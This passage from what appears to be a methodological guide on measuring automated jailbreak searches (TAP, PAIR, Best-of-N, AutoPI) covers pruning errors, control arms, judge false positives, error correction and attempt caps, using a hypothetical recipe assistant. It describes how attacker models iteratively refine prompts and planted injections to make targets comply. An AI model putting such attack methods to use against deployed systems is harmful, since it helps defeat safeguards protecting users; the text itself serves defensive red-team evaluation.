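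To isolate the effect of feedback, the team would have to write proposals without it and send as many of them as the full search sends queries. Even then, the result might not carry over to chatbots, because Jev returns exact probabilities, which show small improvements that would not be visible in the text of a refusal.

### How pruning loses good paths

Pruning saves queries only if it mostly deletes nodes that would have failed. Suppose a path would succeed after ten rounds, and in each round the program has a 10% chance of wrongly deleting the path's current node. The probability that the path survives all ten rounds is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

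| Wrongful deletion rate per round | Paths left after 3 rounds | Paths left after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 90% |
| 5% | 86% | 60% |
| 10% | 73% | 35% |
| 20% | 51% | 11% |

An evaluator that is right 90% of the time would still lose about two-thirds of the good paths in a ten-round search, but a much smaller share when the paths are short.

The damage from pruning errors also depends on how many good paths exist. If three independent paths lead to a success and each has a 35% chance of surviving, at least one survives in 72% of campaigns. A weak target has many such paths, so pruning errors barely lower its measured success rate. A robust target may have only one, and the search will then miss it most of the time.

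In practice, an evaluator's errors are rarely independent. If it marks every request for menu cards as off-topic, that approach is deleted in every branch, and a wider frontier won't help. The program could instead fill one place at random, so that with w = 4 it keeps the three highest-ranked nodes and one of the others. This makes the search somewhat less efficient if the evaluator is good, but keeps some branches it would have pruned if it isn't. The pool for the random choice must include nodes that the off-topic check deleted, or it won't correct that check's mistakes.

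The more candidates a search prunes, the more it matters which ones it keeps. *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (2025) tested this in a multi-stage system that generates visual insights. With the same number of model calls, random pruning did substantially worse than pruning by an evaluator, and its results got worse as it removed a larger share of the candidates.

A tester can't measure the wrongful deletion rate from a normal run, because every successful path in it survived the pruning. A search with random selection provides paths whose survival did not depend on the evaluator. After it finishes, the evaluator can score all its nodes, and the tester can count how often the usual ranking would have deleted a node on a successful path. If those paths contain 40 nodes and the ranking would have deleted 6, the estimated rate is 15% per round. For the off-topic check, the tester can send a random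 sample of the deleted prompts to the target and see whether any succeed. These queries should not count towards the main result.

### Control arms for the recipe assistant

A control arm is a version of the search that differs from the full one in a known way. For example, *Evaluator-in-the-Loop Monte Carlo Tree Search via LLM Agents for Motif Scaffolding* (2026), a study of protein design, let each arm evaluate up to 100 candidates per task. Choosing operations at random solved none of the tasks, following the evaluator's feedback along one path solved 48.0%, and adding a tree raised this to 88.6%.

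Random choice failed completely there but did well in the Value Probes experiments. One reason may be that the protein search's random arm used no feedback, while Jao and Lampinen's auditor could still read the target's replies and respond to them. A tester should therefore say which of the three uses of feedback a control arm removes, rather than just calling it "random".

The recipe company's search has b = 4, w = 4, d = 7 and a cap of 100 attempts per seed. The company could run five controls with the same cap.

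| Control arm | How it spends the 100 attempts | What the full search's lead measures |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Sends the unmodified seed each time | The whole method, including the attacker model |
| Independent prompts | Sends on-topic prompts written from the seed alone | All feedback from the target |
| Separate chains | Revises one prompt for up to seven rounds, then starts again | Branching and ranking together |
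| Random selection | Runs the same tree but keeps four nodes at random | Ranking by score |
| No off-topic check | Runs the same tree but sends every prompt | The off-topic check |

All arms need the same seeds, target settings and success judge, and the four arms with an attacker model must all use the same one. In the random selection arm, the attacker model should still receive the scores, so that only the ranking changes. An arm that runs out of prompts early should restart until it succeeds or reaches the cap, which avoids the problem with TAP's single chains. Testers should report the evaluator's calls separately, because these calls cost money but are not attempts on the target.

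The arms can only differ if the target is neither too weak nor too strong. Almost any method would tie with the others against a target as weak as Mistral Large 3 was in Young's replication of TEMPEST. If every arm fails on the current assistant, the company can compare them on the older version it uses as a positive control.

Fifty seeds may be too few to detect a modest benefit. Suppose the full search succeeds on 20 seeds and random selection on 14. The lead is 12 percentage points, as large as the apparent effect of TAP's off-topic check. Only the seeds on which one method succeeded and the other failed help to distinguish them. If the full search won eight of these and random selection won two, two equally good methods would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time. Repeating the campaigns or adding seeds would make the comparison more reliable.

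Running all five controls could take up to 25,000 attempts, five times as many as the main test. If the company can run only one, it should choose random selection, which tests the ranking directly and also supplies the paths for estimating wrongful deletions. If the ranked search does no better than random selection, the testers can drop the ranking and stop calling the evaluator, provided that something else still detects successes.

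## Preventing the search from exploiting judge errors

Suppose a company checks its judge on a few hundred harmless replies and finds that it wrongly accepts 1% of them. That is good enough for scoring single replies. But a search campaign ends at the first reply the judge accepts, and each refusal it correctly rejects leads to another attempt. The chance that the campaign ends on a wrongly accepted reply therefore grows with the number of refusals judged.

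### One error in a hundred replies

Take a target that never fails, and a judge that wrongly accepts each reply with probability f, independently of the others. The probability that a campaign of K attempts ends in a false success is:

```
1 - (1 - f)^K
```

With f = 1% and K = 100, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. The recipe company would report successes on about 32 of its 50 seeds even if the assistant had never broken a rule.

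| False-positive rate per reply | K = 1 | K = 10 | K = 100 | K = 340 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 29% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 97% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% | almost 100% |

To keep false successes to 5% of campaigns with 100 attempts each, the judge could wrongly count only about one in 2,000 harmless replies as a success. Confirming that error rate with 95% confidence would require testing the judge on nearly 6,000 labelled harmless replies without a single error.

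### Robust targets suffer most

Real targets do sometimes fail, so a search finds a mixture of genuine and false successes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the proportions for programs that generate many answers to a maths or coding problem and submit one that a checker accepts. The formula also holds for a search that stops at the first accepted reply, provided that the attempts are independent:

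```
genuine share of accepted replies = TPR × p / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 - p))

p   = probability that one attempt gets a genuine success
TPR = true-positive rate: how often the judge accepts a genuine success
FPR = false-positive rate: how often it accepts any other reply
```

The table applies this to campaigns of up to 100 attempts, with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%.

| Chance of genuine success per attempt | Campaigns reported as successful | Campaigns that end in a genuine success | Campaigns a perfect judge would report |
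|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 91% | 100% |
| 1% | 85% | 41% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 67% | 6% | 10% |
| 0 | 63% | 0 | 0 |

The reported rates make the targets look much more alike than they are. If a developer cut the chance of failure per attempt from 1% to 0.1%, the reported rate would fall only from 85% to 67%.

False positives can also stop a campaign before it finds a genuine success. In the second row, this lowers the share of campaigns that end in a genuine success from 63% with a perfect judge to 41%. Removing the false successes afterwards would therefore give a rate that is too low.

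False negatives do less damage than false positives. If the judge misses a success, the search continues and may find another. The exception is a judge that always misses successes on a particular seed.

Evidence from mathematics shows the same pattern. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) had human experts check solutions that an automatic verifier had accepted. The experts found that 28% of the accepted solutions were wrong when a problem needed two attempts before one passed, 35% when it needed three or four, and 49% when it needed five to eight. Two language models that rechecked the solutions found only about a quarter to a half of the errors the experts found.

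*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) notes that repeated sampling has no memory, so repetition does not in itself make the judge worse. The paper attributes the rise in false positives to the tasks that remain. Easy tasks succeed within a few attempts, and false positives are more likely on the hard ones that are left. In a red-team test, a success on the ninetieth attempt therefore deserves more suspicion than one on the second.

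### Correlated errors and optimisation

Assuming that the judge's errors are independent can overstate the rate of false successes. A judge with an average false-positive rate of 1% might make all its errors on a tenth of the seeds, where it wrongly accepts 10% of replies. Almost every campaign on those seeds would end in a false success, but no others would, so the overall rate would be 10% instead of 63%.

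A tree search can push the rate up again, because it builds on replies that scored well instead of drawing them at random. Suppose the recipe company's evaluator gives a few extra points to any refusal that rhymes. The search will keep those branches, and because rhyme raises the score, the attacker model will steer later rounds toward more and better rhyming refusals, until the evaluator mistakes one for a poem. The judge's error rate on ordinary refusals is a poor guide to how often this will happen.

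*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of safety judges, distinguishes two ways an attack can unintentionally exploit a judge. An attack that only samples many replies, such as Best-of-N, accumulates false positives because each reply is another chance for the judge to err. An attack that uses the judge's score to choose its next step can also move towards the judge's weaknesses. The audit counts PAIR among the attacks that do neither, although PAIR's attacker model receives the judge's scores. TAP also uses those scores to prune, so it is open to both problems.

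### Equally vulnerable targets with different success rates

Chouldechova and colleagues give the general relation between the measured success rate and α, the true success probability:

```
expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 - α)
```

They illustrate this with two equally vulnerable systems, with α = 0.5 for both. The judge is right about 80% of the replies from each system, but it makes different kinds of mistake for the two systems.

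| | TPR | FPR | Calculation | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 | 0.46 |
| System B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 | 0.60 |

System B looks 14 percentage points more vulnerable only because the judge is more lenient with its replies. Overall accuracy would not reveal this, since it is the same for both.

How often a judge errs can depend on the target model and the attack method. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of replying safely for harmful compliance, an error that was rare with other models. Attacks that append strings of nonsense may draw confused replies, which judges are prone to misread as successes.

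The formula describes one reply per seed. For a search, TPR and FPR have to be rates per campaign, which can be very different from the rates per reply. With 100 attempts, an FPR of 1% per reply becomes 63% per campaign if the errors are independent.

### Judges against human labels

Two projects from 2024 set the pattern for automatic judging. HarmBench supplied harmful requests and a classifier to judge the replies, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters. StrongREJECT tightened the definition of success. As Zhang and colleagues summarise it, a reply has to give meaningful help with the harmful request, not just avoid the language of refusal. Developers usually validated such judges against human ratings of a fixed set of replies, and agreement was generally high.

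Later studies examined replies unlike those in the validation sets. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing only the style of a model's output could raise a judge's false-negative rate by as much as 0.24 on the same dataset.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* is the largest of these checks, with human labels for 6,642 replies from four open-weight targets and five attacks, including PAIR but no tree search. The StrongREJECT judge first selected replies it classified as harmful, and people then rated each from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. They rated 5,205 replies harmless and 1,437 harmful, so about 78% of the successes in the sample were false. The paper swaps the percentages for harmless and harmful replies, but its statement that ratings become rarer from 1 to 5 fits the counts.

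Four other judges then classified a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. Most did little better than the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. The HarmBench classifier, for instance, correctly classified 45% of the replies that Llama 3.1 8B gave to unmodified requests and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

Judges may do better on ordinary replies than these figures suggest, because the selection had removed the plain refusals, which any judge can recognise, and left replies that had already convinced one judge. Some of the disagreement may also be about definitions, since the human raters counted partial compliance as harmful even when the information was wrong. But the replies that a search reports as successes have been through the same kind of selection, so the audit is still a good reason for caution about confirming them with a second classifier.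 It did not test a current frontier model with a rubric written for each seed, which may well do better.

Zhang and colleagues studied how the choice of judge affects a whole search. Seven models first judged the same stored replies from one target, Kimi, and reported failure rates between 0% and 5.5%. Each then guided its own adaptive search, with the same GPT model writing the prompts, and the reported rates ranged from 27.7% to 77%. Every search produced different replies, so this range reflects the judges' leniency, the effect of their feedback on the search, and some chance. Across all 49 pairings of attacker and judge, the attacker alone accounted for 73.9% of the variation and the judge alone for 5.6%. The choice of judge made the most difference with the strongest attacker.

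### TAP's human labels and alternative evaluators

Mehrotra and colleagues used GPT-4 as both evaluator and success judge for TAP. Averaged over all nine targets, TAP's success rate was 78% when GPT-4 judged the replies and 66% when the researchers judged them. PAIR's averages were 58% and 53%, so TAP's lead shrank from about 20 percentage points to 13. A method that relies more on the judge's scores should show a larger drop under human judgement, but the two methods also differed in how many attempts they could make.

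The largest gap was on Google's PaLM 2, where GPT-4 counted 49 successes on 50 seeds and the human readers counted 35. At least 14 of the 49 (29%) were false by the human standard. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the human count was slightly higher than GPT-4's. The judge therefore erred in both directions, and comparing totals understates how often it was wrong.

Mehrotra and colleagues also replaced the evaluator with cheaper ones, and had GPT-4 judge the final result each time. These are the results against GPT-4 Turbo:

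| Evaluator guiding the search | Success rate per seed, judged by GPT-4 | Mean queries per seed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 84% | 22.5 |
| Llama Guard | 26% | 78.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4% | 4.4 |
| Check for refusal phrases | 4% | 5.6 |

With GPT-3.5 Turbo or the phrase check as the evaluator, most campaigns stopped after about five queries on a reply that GPT-4 rejected on re-scoring. Either evaluator's own verdicts would have given a very high success rate, while the re-scored results alone would have made GPT-4 Turbo, the target, look robust, but neither figure is a good measure of its robustness.

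Llama Guard failed differently, since its campaigns ran longer than the original ones. It received the reply without the request, so it could judge whether the reply was unsafe but not whether it answered the seed. Like the phrase check, it ran without the off-topic filter. The 84% in the top row is the least independent figure because GPT-4 was checking its own decisions.

### A separate success judge

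The simplest fix is to use one model, the evaluator, to guide the search and another, the success judge, to decide which attempts succeed. A reply that exploits a quirk only the evaluator has then doesn't count as a success. The success judge adds little compute because it only needs to check the replies that the evaluator accepts.

When the success judge rejects a reply, the search should resume with its remaining attempts. Otherwise the test will undercount successful attacks, as TAP did with GPT-3.5 Turbo. But resuming also gives the search more chances to find a reply that both judges wrongly accept, and that risk depends on how often they make the same mistake.

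Suppose the evaluator wrongly accepts 5% of harmless replies. If the success judge also accepts 5% of those wrongly accepted replies, only 0.25% of harmless replies pass both, and a campaign of 100 attempts has a 22% chance of a false success. If the success judge accepts half of them, the chance is 92%, close to the 99% with the evaluator alone. The tester has to measure the success judge's error rate on replies that the evaluator wrongly accepted, because its error rate on ordinary replies would not distinguish these cases.

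Different models can still make the same errors. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% on replies that all the other judges had got wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues found that using a separate scorer instead of the judge to pick the best of many replies lowered the measured success rate only modestly. That is weak evidence against separating the scorer from the judge, because the two had the same kind of training on similar data. A judge from another developer, with a rubric for each seed, is a better choice than a second copy of the evaluator with new instructions.

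Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict removes random errors but reinforces consistent ones. Iyengar compared a single call with a majority of nine, with each call going to one of eight language-model judges chosen at random. On a set of hard science questions, the majority accepted 25% fewer wrong answers and 7% more correct ones. On a set of maths problems, it accepted 5% more wrong answers and only 3% more correct ones, because most of the judges accepted many of the same wrong answers. Extra calls raise the share of accepted answers that are correct only if they multiply the acceptance rate for correct answers by more than the rate for wrong ones. A tester can check this on a few dozen labelled replies before paying for the extra calls.

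### Repeating the winning prompt

The tester can also resend each prompt reported as successful to the target, perhaps ten times, and judge the new replies. For 20 prompts, this takes 200 extra queries, which should not count towards the attempt cap.

A prompt that works nine times out of ten exposes a reliable weakness. If a prompt works once and then fails ten times, the original reply may have been a rare sample or a judging error, and someone should read it. If the judgment was correct, the reply still counts as a success even if the prompt never works again, provided that the threat model allows the attacker K attempts. The share of repeats that succeed separately measures how reliable the attack would be for someone who copied the prompt.

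At temperature 0, the target will usually give the same reply each time, so repeats add nothing. And if the judge consistently misreads the kind of reply this prompt produces, all ten repeats may pass despite the error.

As a related precaution, *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several accepted replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of accepted replies are genuine, as in its sample, and the errors are independent, a set of ten has a 92% chance of containing at least one genuine reply. Correlated errors would lower that figure, and a person still has to read the ten replies to find out which are genuine.

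### Human review

For a small test, a person should read every reported success, as the recipe company's specification requires. That means reading 20 replies, or somewhat more if the reader rejects some and the search resumes. People make mistakes too, so two readers should label at least some of the replies independently, without knowing which method produced them.

In a larger test, the tester can review a random sample of the reported successes. If readers confirm 35 of 50, about 70% are genuine, and a reported success rate of 40% becomes 28%. This correction works for a search that stops at its first accepted reply. It lowers the rate too much when a campaign has several accepted replies, because the campaign is a genuine success if any one of them is real.

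Reviewers should also read some rejected replies, since a low success rate may mean that the judge misses most successes. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge for customer-service agents that detected only about a fifth of the known problem types. In one batch it reported no problems, and no statistical method could recover the true rate from that zero. The recipe company's campaigns could produce several thousand rejected replies, most of them plain refusals. A random sample of 200 would show if the judge often misses successes but could easily overlook rare errors, so it makes sense to add the highest-scoring rejected replies as a separate group.

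### Correcting the rate statistically

If the testers know the judge's error rates, they can solve the judge-error formula for α. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening in 1978, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in the same terms as here:

```
corrected rate = (ASR - FPR) / (TPR - FPR)
```

It requires the TPR to be higher than the FPR, so the judge must do better than chance.

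Suppose the recipe company had skipped human confirmation, and its judge had reported successes on 20 of the 50 seeds, an ASR of 0.40. To estimate the error rates, people label 200 other campaigns from the same search. The judge had reported success in 90 of the 100 campaigns that contained a genuine success and in 20 of the 100 that didn't. So TPR = 0.90, FPR = 0.20, and:

```
corrected rate = (0.40 - 0.20) / (0.90 - 0.20) = 0.29
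```

The judge's error rates are estimates, so the confidence interval has to include their uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an interval that combines the uncertainty from the test and from the labelled set. Here the 95% interval runs from 8% to 50%. With 500 seeds and the same rates, it would run from 17% to 38%.

Lee and colleagues also show how to divide the labelling effort. In the 500-seed version, over 90% of the uncertainty from the labelled campaigns comes from the false-positive rate, so most additional labels should go to campaigns without a genuine success. These take longer to label, because a reader may have to go through 100 replies to confirm that none is a success.

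The error rates must come from the same target and the same search method. Lee and colleagues show that the correction can still hold when the mix of replies changes, if the judge's errors depend only on whether a reply is truly a success. That condition is unlikely to hold when a search has optimised replies against a score. In the example from Chouldechova and colleagues, applying System A's error rates to both systems would leave A at 0.50 and move B from 0.60 to 0.73, further from the truth.

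In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a case where using the same judge error rates for two models made the better one appear confidently worse. A mismatch between the shared rates and each model's own does more harm when the judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate (TPR − FPR) is small, because the correction formula divides by this difference. When one judge marked biology answers, the difference was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other, and the latter was not clearly distinguishable from zero. With a judge that weak, Fiedler advises treating every corrected estimate with more caution instead of just switching formulas.

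The correction also can't recover genuine successes that a campaign missed by stopping on a false one. It isn't worth the effort for a test of 50 seeds, because the company would have to label four times as many campaigns as the test contains and would still not know whether the true rate was nearer 10% or 50%. Reading the 20 reported successes, and resuming the search wherever one turns out to be false, would take far less work and give a better answer.

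## Setting the cap on attempts per seed

A higher cap gives the search more chances to find a real weakness, but also gives the judge more chances to mistake a harmless reply for a successful attack. The cap also affects how to interpret the success rate. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) attacked AI agents with planted instructions, allowing 800 attempts per task. The attack succeeded on 8.8% of tasks against the model they had trained to resist it, and on 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defended model. A rate of 8.8% is low after 800 attempts per task, but would be worrying if the attacker had only one.

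### What to count

| The tester caps | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the target | Each query is one chance for the target to fail | One query to an agent can start a long series of actions |
| Rounds | Easy to program | The number of attempts depends on the tree's shape and on how many prompts the evaluator deletes |
| Tokens | Tracks computing cost | A wordy attacker model gets fewer attempts |
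| Money | Keeps the test within budget | The cap changes whenever prices do |
| Time | Suits a test with a deadline | Faster hardware allows more attempts |

Queries to the target are usually the best thing to cap, because the company can see and limit them. An attacker can run the attacker model and the evaluator at home without anyone noticing. The other limits can serve as a safety stop, as long as the log records which limit ended each campaign.

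Calls to the attacker model and the judge need their own counts, because they rarely match the number of attempts. If only 40% of the attacker model's prompts stay on topic, a search needs 250 attacker calls and 250 off-topic checks to make 100 attempts. Those attempts add 100 calls to the target and 100 to score its replies, for a total of 700 model calls. The judge's count can also be much lower than the target's. *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model to read each reply first and give plain refusals a zero, so the large judge has fewer replies to read when the target refuses more often.

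An attempt can take far more computing with one search program than with another. *AutoPI* reports that one of its own attempts takes about 0.6 seconds of graphics-processor time, compared with about 14 for PIMiner, a rival program whose attacker model writes around ten thousand tokens per attempt. With equal computing power, PIMiner could make 32 attempts per scenario and AutoPI's full search 529, but PIMiner still succeeded on more scenarios, 57.3% against 42.9%. A tester who pays for the processors needs to compare programs at equal computing power, but a company that wants to know how many suspicious messages it can tolerate should compare them at the same number of attempts.

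### One attempt and K attempts

The formula for false successes also gives the chance of a genuine one. If each attempt on a seed succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

```
success within K attempts, one seed  = 1 - (1 - p)^K
success within K attempts, all seeds = the average of 1 - (1 - p)^K over the seeds
```

Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if each attempt succeeds with probability p = 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 1% with one attempt, 60% with 90 and 98% with 400, even though the target is equally vulnerable in all three cases. The published comparison between the best of 392 replies (eight from each of 49 sampling settings) and a single GCG reply did not account for this. GCG had tried 500 versions of each prompt to reach its final one, and Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would have used its best result from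 392 of those versions.

The order of the calculation matters when seeds differ. A tester has to apply the formula to each seed and then take the average, because targets with the same average p can have very different success rates within K attempts. These three targets all have a one-attempt success rate of 1%:

| Chance of success per attempt | K = 1 | K = 10 | K = 100 | K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
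| 1% on every seed | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 10% on a tenth of the seeds, 0 on the rest | 1% | 6.5% | 10% | 10% |
| 100% on one seed in a hundred, 0 on the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The third target has a few serious weaknesses that its developer can find with one attempt per seed and then fix. No seed stands out for the first target, and a persistent attacker will succeed on nearly every one.

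Chouldechova and colleagues found this kind of difference in a real model. They sampled 49 replies per request from Llama 2 chat models at each of 49 sampling settings. The one-attempt success rate stayed near 0.2 at all but the highest temperatures, while the rate of at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, the chance of success per attempt fell on many requests, but on others it rose from practically zero to slightly above zero, which is often enough to produce a success within 49 attempts.

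A defence that stops a larger share of attempts can still fail on just as many requests. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested two defences separately on a small Gemma model, making 100 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests. SAGE, which prompts the model to assess each request before answering it, stopped 99.8% of attempts, and a separate classifier stopped 95.6%. About 20 attempts got past SAGE, spread over 12 requests, while about 440 got past the classifier, concentrated on 10.

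In early runs, the same researchers mistakenly used a fixed prompt and ran the target at temperature 0, so the 100 attempts on each request were in effect a single attempt. To catch this, they now recommend dividing the number of distinct replies on a seed by the number of attempts. In their corrected main runs, this ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00. A low ratio does not always mean the setup is faulty, since a filter that blocks every attempt may return the same refusal each time.

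The cap can also determine which of two attacks looks stronger. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 mini with a trained attacker model called ADV-LLM and with the random prompt changes of Best-of-N. The trained attacker did better with one attempt per request, but the random changes had overtaken it by 15 attempts.

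### Campaigns that reach the cap

Suppose the recipe company tries its search on ten seeds with a cap of 100 attempts per seed. Four campaigns succeed, at attempts 5, 12, 30 and 80, and the other six reach the cap without succeeding. The mean number of attempts is 31.75 for the successful campaigns but 72.7 for all ten, because the six failures used 100 attempts each.

These averages answer different questions, and neither is the number of attempts it takes to break a typical seed. The 72.7 is useful for budgeting. The 31.75 describes only the seeds that were easy enough to break within 100 attempts, and it falls if the testers lower the cap:

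| Cap | Seeds broken | Mean attempts, successful campaigns | Mean attempts, all campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 of 10 | 5 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 3 of 10 | 15.7 | 39.7 |
| 100 | 4 of 10 | 31.75 | 72.7 |

A tester could make an attack look twice as efficient by halving the cap. The published averages for PAIR and TAP come from runs with different caps, so a reader can't compare them directly.

The six failed campaigns are what statisticians call censored observations. We know only that a success would have taken more than 100 attempts, if it had come at all. Patients who are still alive when a medical trial ends are censored in the same way. It would be wrong to record the six as successes at attempt 100 or to leave them out. The median number of attempts to break a seed is also unknown, but it must be more than 100 because fewer than half of the seeds had been broken by then.

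Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, shows how much leaving out the hard seeds can change the result. His statistical model of repeated attacks treats requests that never succeeded as censored. When he instead analysed only the requests with enough successes to fit individually, Llama 3.1 8B looked considerably more vulnerable. By his figures, the typical success rate per attempt would be about 13% instead of 6%.

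Some campaigns stop before the cap for unrelated reasons, such as a network failure. The usual way to account for this is the Kaplan–Meier method, which at each success counts only the seeds still being attacked. If one of the six failed campaigns had stopped at attempt 40, six seeds would have remained at the time of the success on attempt 80. The estimated share of unbroken seeds would then fall from 70% to 70% × 5/6, or 58%, and the estimated success rate within 100 attempts would be 42% instead of 40%.

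This correction assumes that the interruption was unrelated to the seed's difficulty. That is reasonable for a network failure, but doubtful if the campaign stopped because its frontier emptied or its attacker model refused to continue, since both may happen more often on the hardest seeds.

### Reading the curve

A graph of success rate against number of attempts makes better use of the results than any average. For the ten seeds, the line starts at zero and steps up to 10% at attempt 5, 20% at attempt 12, 30% at attempt 30 and 40% at attempt 80. It then stays flat until attempt 100, where it ends. Extending the flat line further would imply that more attempts would fail, which nobody has tested.

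The line gives the success rate for every cap up to 100, so a reader considering a less persistent attacker can look at attempt 20 instead. This works only if the search would have behaved the same way with the lower cap. ContextualJailbreak, for example, increasingly favours high-scoring prompts as a run goes on, at a pace based on 100 attempts per request, so a run planned for 50 attempts might not match the first 50 attempts of a run planned for 100.

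Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues measured such curves on 50 harmful requests. Their judge scored replies from 0 to 5, where 4 is a nearly complete answer and 5 is a detailed guide a novice could follow.

| Target | Score of 4 or more within 10 / 50 / 100 attempts | Score of 5 within 10 / 50 / 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 100% / 100% / 100% | 62% / 88% / 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96% / 100% / 100% | 36% / 68% / 90% |
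| GPT-OSS 20B | 76% / 96% / 100% | 48% / 78% / 90% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 40% / 74% / 90% | 28% / 46% / 72% |

On GPT-OSS 120B, the most robust of the four targets, attempts 51 to 100 added 16 percentage points at the lower threshold and 26 at the higher one, where attempts 11 to 50 had added only 18. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues conclude that attempts beyond the fiftieth bring limited benefit, which is true for the weaker targets at the lower threshold, where there was little left to gain. A cap of 50 would have made GPT-OSS 120B look much safer than a cap of 100 did, while hardly changing the results for Qwen3 at the lower threshold. A tester who sets the cap by trying the search on an easy model will probably set it too low for a more robust one.

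The structure of the search in *AutoPI* sets its caps on attempts. The first version tries one ready-made injection and then writes one for each of 132 techniques in a catalogue, for a total of 133 attempts. The second also reworks each of those 132 injections three times, for a total of 529. The third keeps reworking the ready-made injection as well, for up to 601. Against Qwen3.6-35B, the second version raised the success rate from 24.4% to 42.9%. The last 72 attempts of the third version added only 1.2 percentage points.

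A search can still find new things after one curve flattens. The third version had found all its successful broad techniques by attempt 100, although it went on breaking new scenarios with them. The sweep found seven more after that point. A team that wants examples for training the next model may therefore need a different cap from one that wants a success rate.

A curve can also level off because the target cannot do what the attacker wants. To estimate this ceiling, the AutoPI team gave the agent each of the attacker's tasks as an ordinary user request and counted the tasks it completed at least once in 50 runs.

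### Dividing up the attempts

With 100 attempts for a seed, a tester can run one deep search or several short ones from fresh starts. Chao and colleagues found that many short searches worked better for PAIR, possibly because a bad first idea can trap a search. If only a fifth of fresh starts can lead to a success, one search of 100 attempts succeeds at most 20% of the time, while five searches of 20 attempts get five chances at a good start. If a search that starts well succeeds within 20 attempts half the time, each short search has a 10% chance, and at least one of the five succeeds 41% of the time. But if every success takes at least 30 attempts, the short searches never succeed.

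AutoPI's sweep resembles a series of short restarts, while its third version is one long refinement. On the AgentDojo benchmark, which supplies a strong injection to refine, the long refinement broke more scenarios with the same 529 attempts. On a second benchmark, where the same injection failed in all 41 scenarios before any reworking, the sweep broke 14 scenarios and the long refinement broke 12. That difference is tiny, but it fits the idea that long refinement works better when the starting point is good.

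Attempts from all restarts should count toward the seed's cap. Five searches of 100 attempts each make 500 attempts, so a tester who reports the result as success within 100 attempts describes a weaker attacker than the one the test used.

An attempt can also use a new prompt or repeat an earlier one. Biroli varied both, using random changes to the prompt instead of an attacker model, and found that a few repeats raised the success rate about as much as the same number of new variations. The point at which returns from repeating diminish depends on the model, and he estimated it at around 2 repeats for Llama 3.1 8B and 15 for Gemma 2 9B. Repeats save calls to the attacker model, but they give a tree search less information.

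The simplest way to divide the budget among seeds is to give every seed the same cap, K. The result is then the success rate within K attempts. A search that moves attempts to promising seeds will usually break more seeds on the same budget. But it stops early on seeds that look hopeless, and the Kaplan–Meier method no longer works because it assumes that campaigns are cut short for reasons unrelated to the seed's difficulty.

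CART, the adaptive program that Zhang and colleagues built, moves its budget between categories of risk instead of individual seeds. It uses Thompson sampling, a standard method for balancing exploration and exploitation. For a category with n tests and f failures so far, the program draws a random number from this distribution:

```
Beta(f + 1, n - f + 1)
```

The beta distribution describes plausible values of an unknown probability, and it is wide when there are few tests. The program draws one number from each category's distribution and tests the category with the highest number.

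For example, suppose the target has failed 3 of 10 tests in one category and none of 2 in another. The second category gets the higher number about a third of the time, because two tests are weak evidence. If the target had instead passed all 20 tests in the second category, that category would get the higher number only about 1% of the time. The program therefore keeps returning to categories it has tested little, without running many more tests on those it has tested thoroughly.

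In the main experiments, CART used this rule for only part of the run. It first scanned every category, based every fourth test on a stored seed, and followed up weaknesses with a probability of 55% in the remaining rounds. Each run had 1,000 or 3,200 rounds and no separate cap on attempts per seed. The resulting failure rate has no K, so it should not be compared with a success rate within 100 attempts. Zhang and colleagues recommend that a study meant to confirm their findings register its budgets in advance.

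A sensible compromise is to give every seed the same cap, record the result, and then spend any remaining money on the seeds that came closest to success. The extra successes can help the developer fix the model, but they should not count toward the main success rate.

### Forecasting success beyond the cap

Some attackers can afford far more attempts than a tester can. Researchers have therefore tried to predict the success rate at a high cap from results at a low one. An early example is *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the attack of that name. Feng and colleagues describe the pattern that it found, where N is the number of attempts:

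```
-log(success rate within N attempts) ≈ a × N^(-c)
```

This is a straight line on suitable logarithmic axes, so a tester can extend it. But the slope c varies between attacks, targets and judges, and nobody knows it before running a test.

Feng and colleagues get a similar curve by assuming that the seeds' success probabilities follow a beta distribution. They fit the distribution to the results of n attempts per seed and then predict the share of seeds that would survive N attempts:

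```
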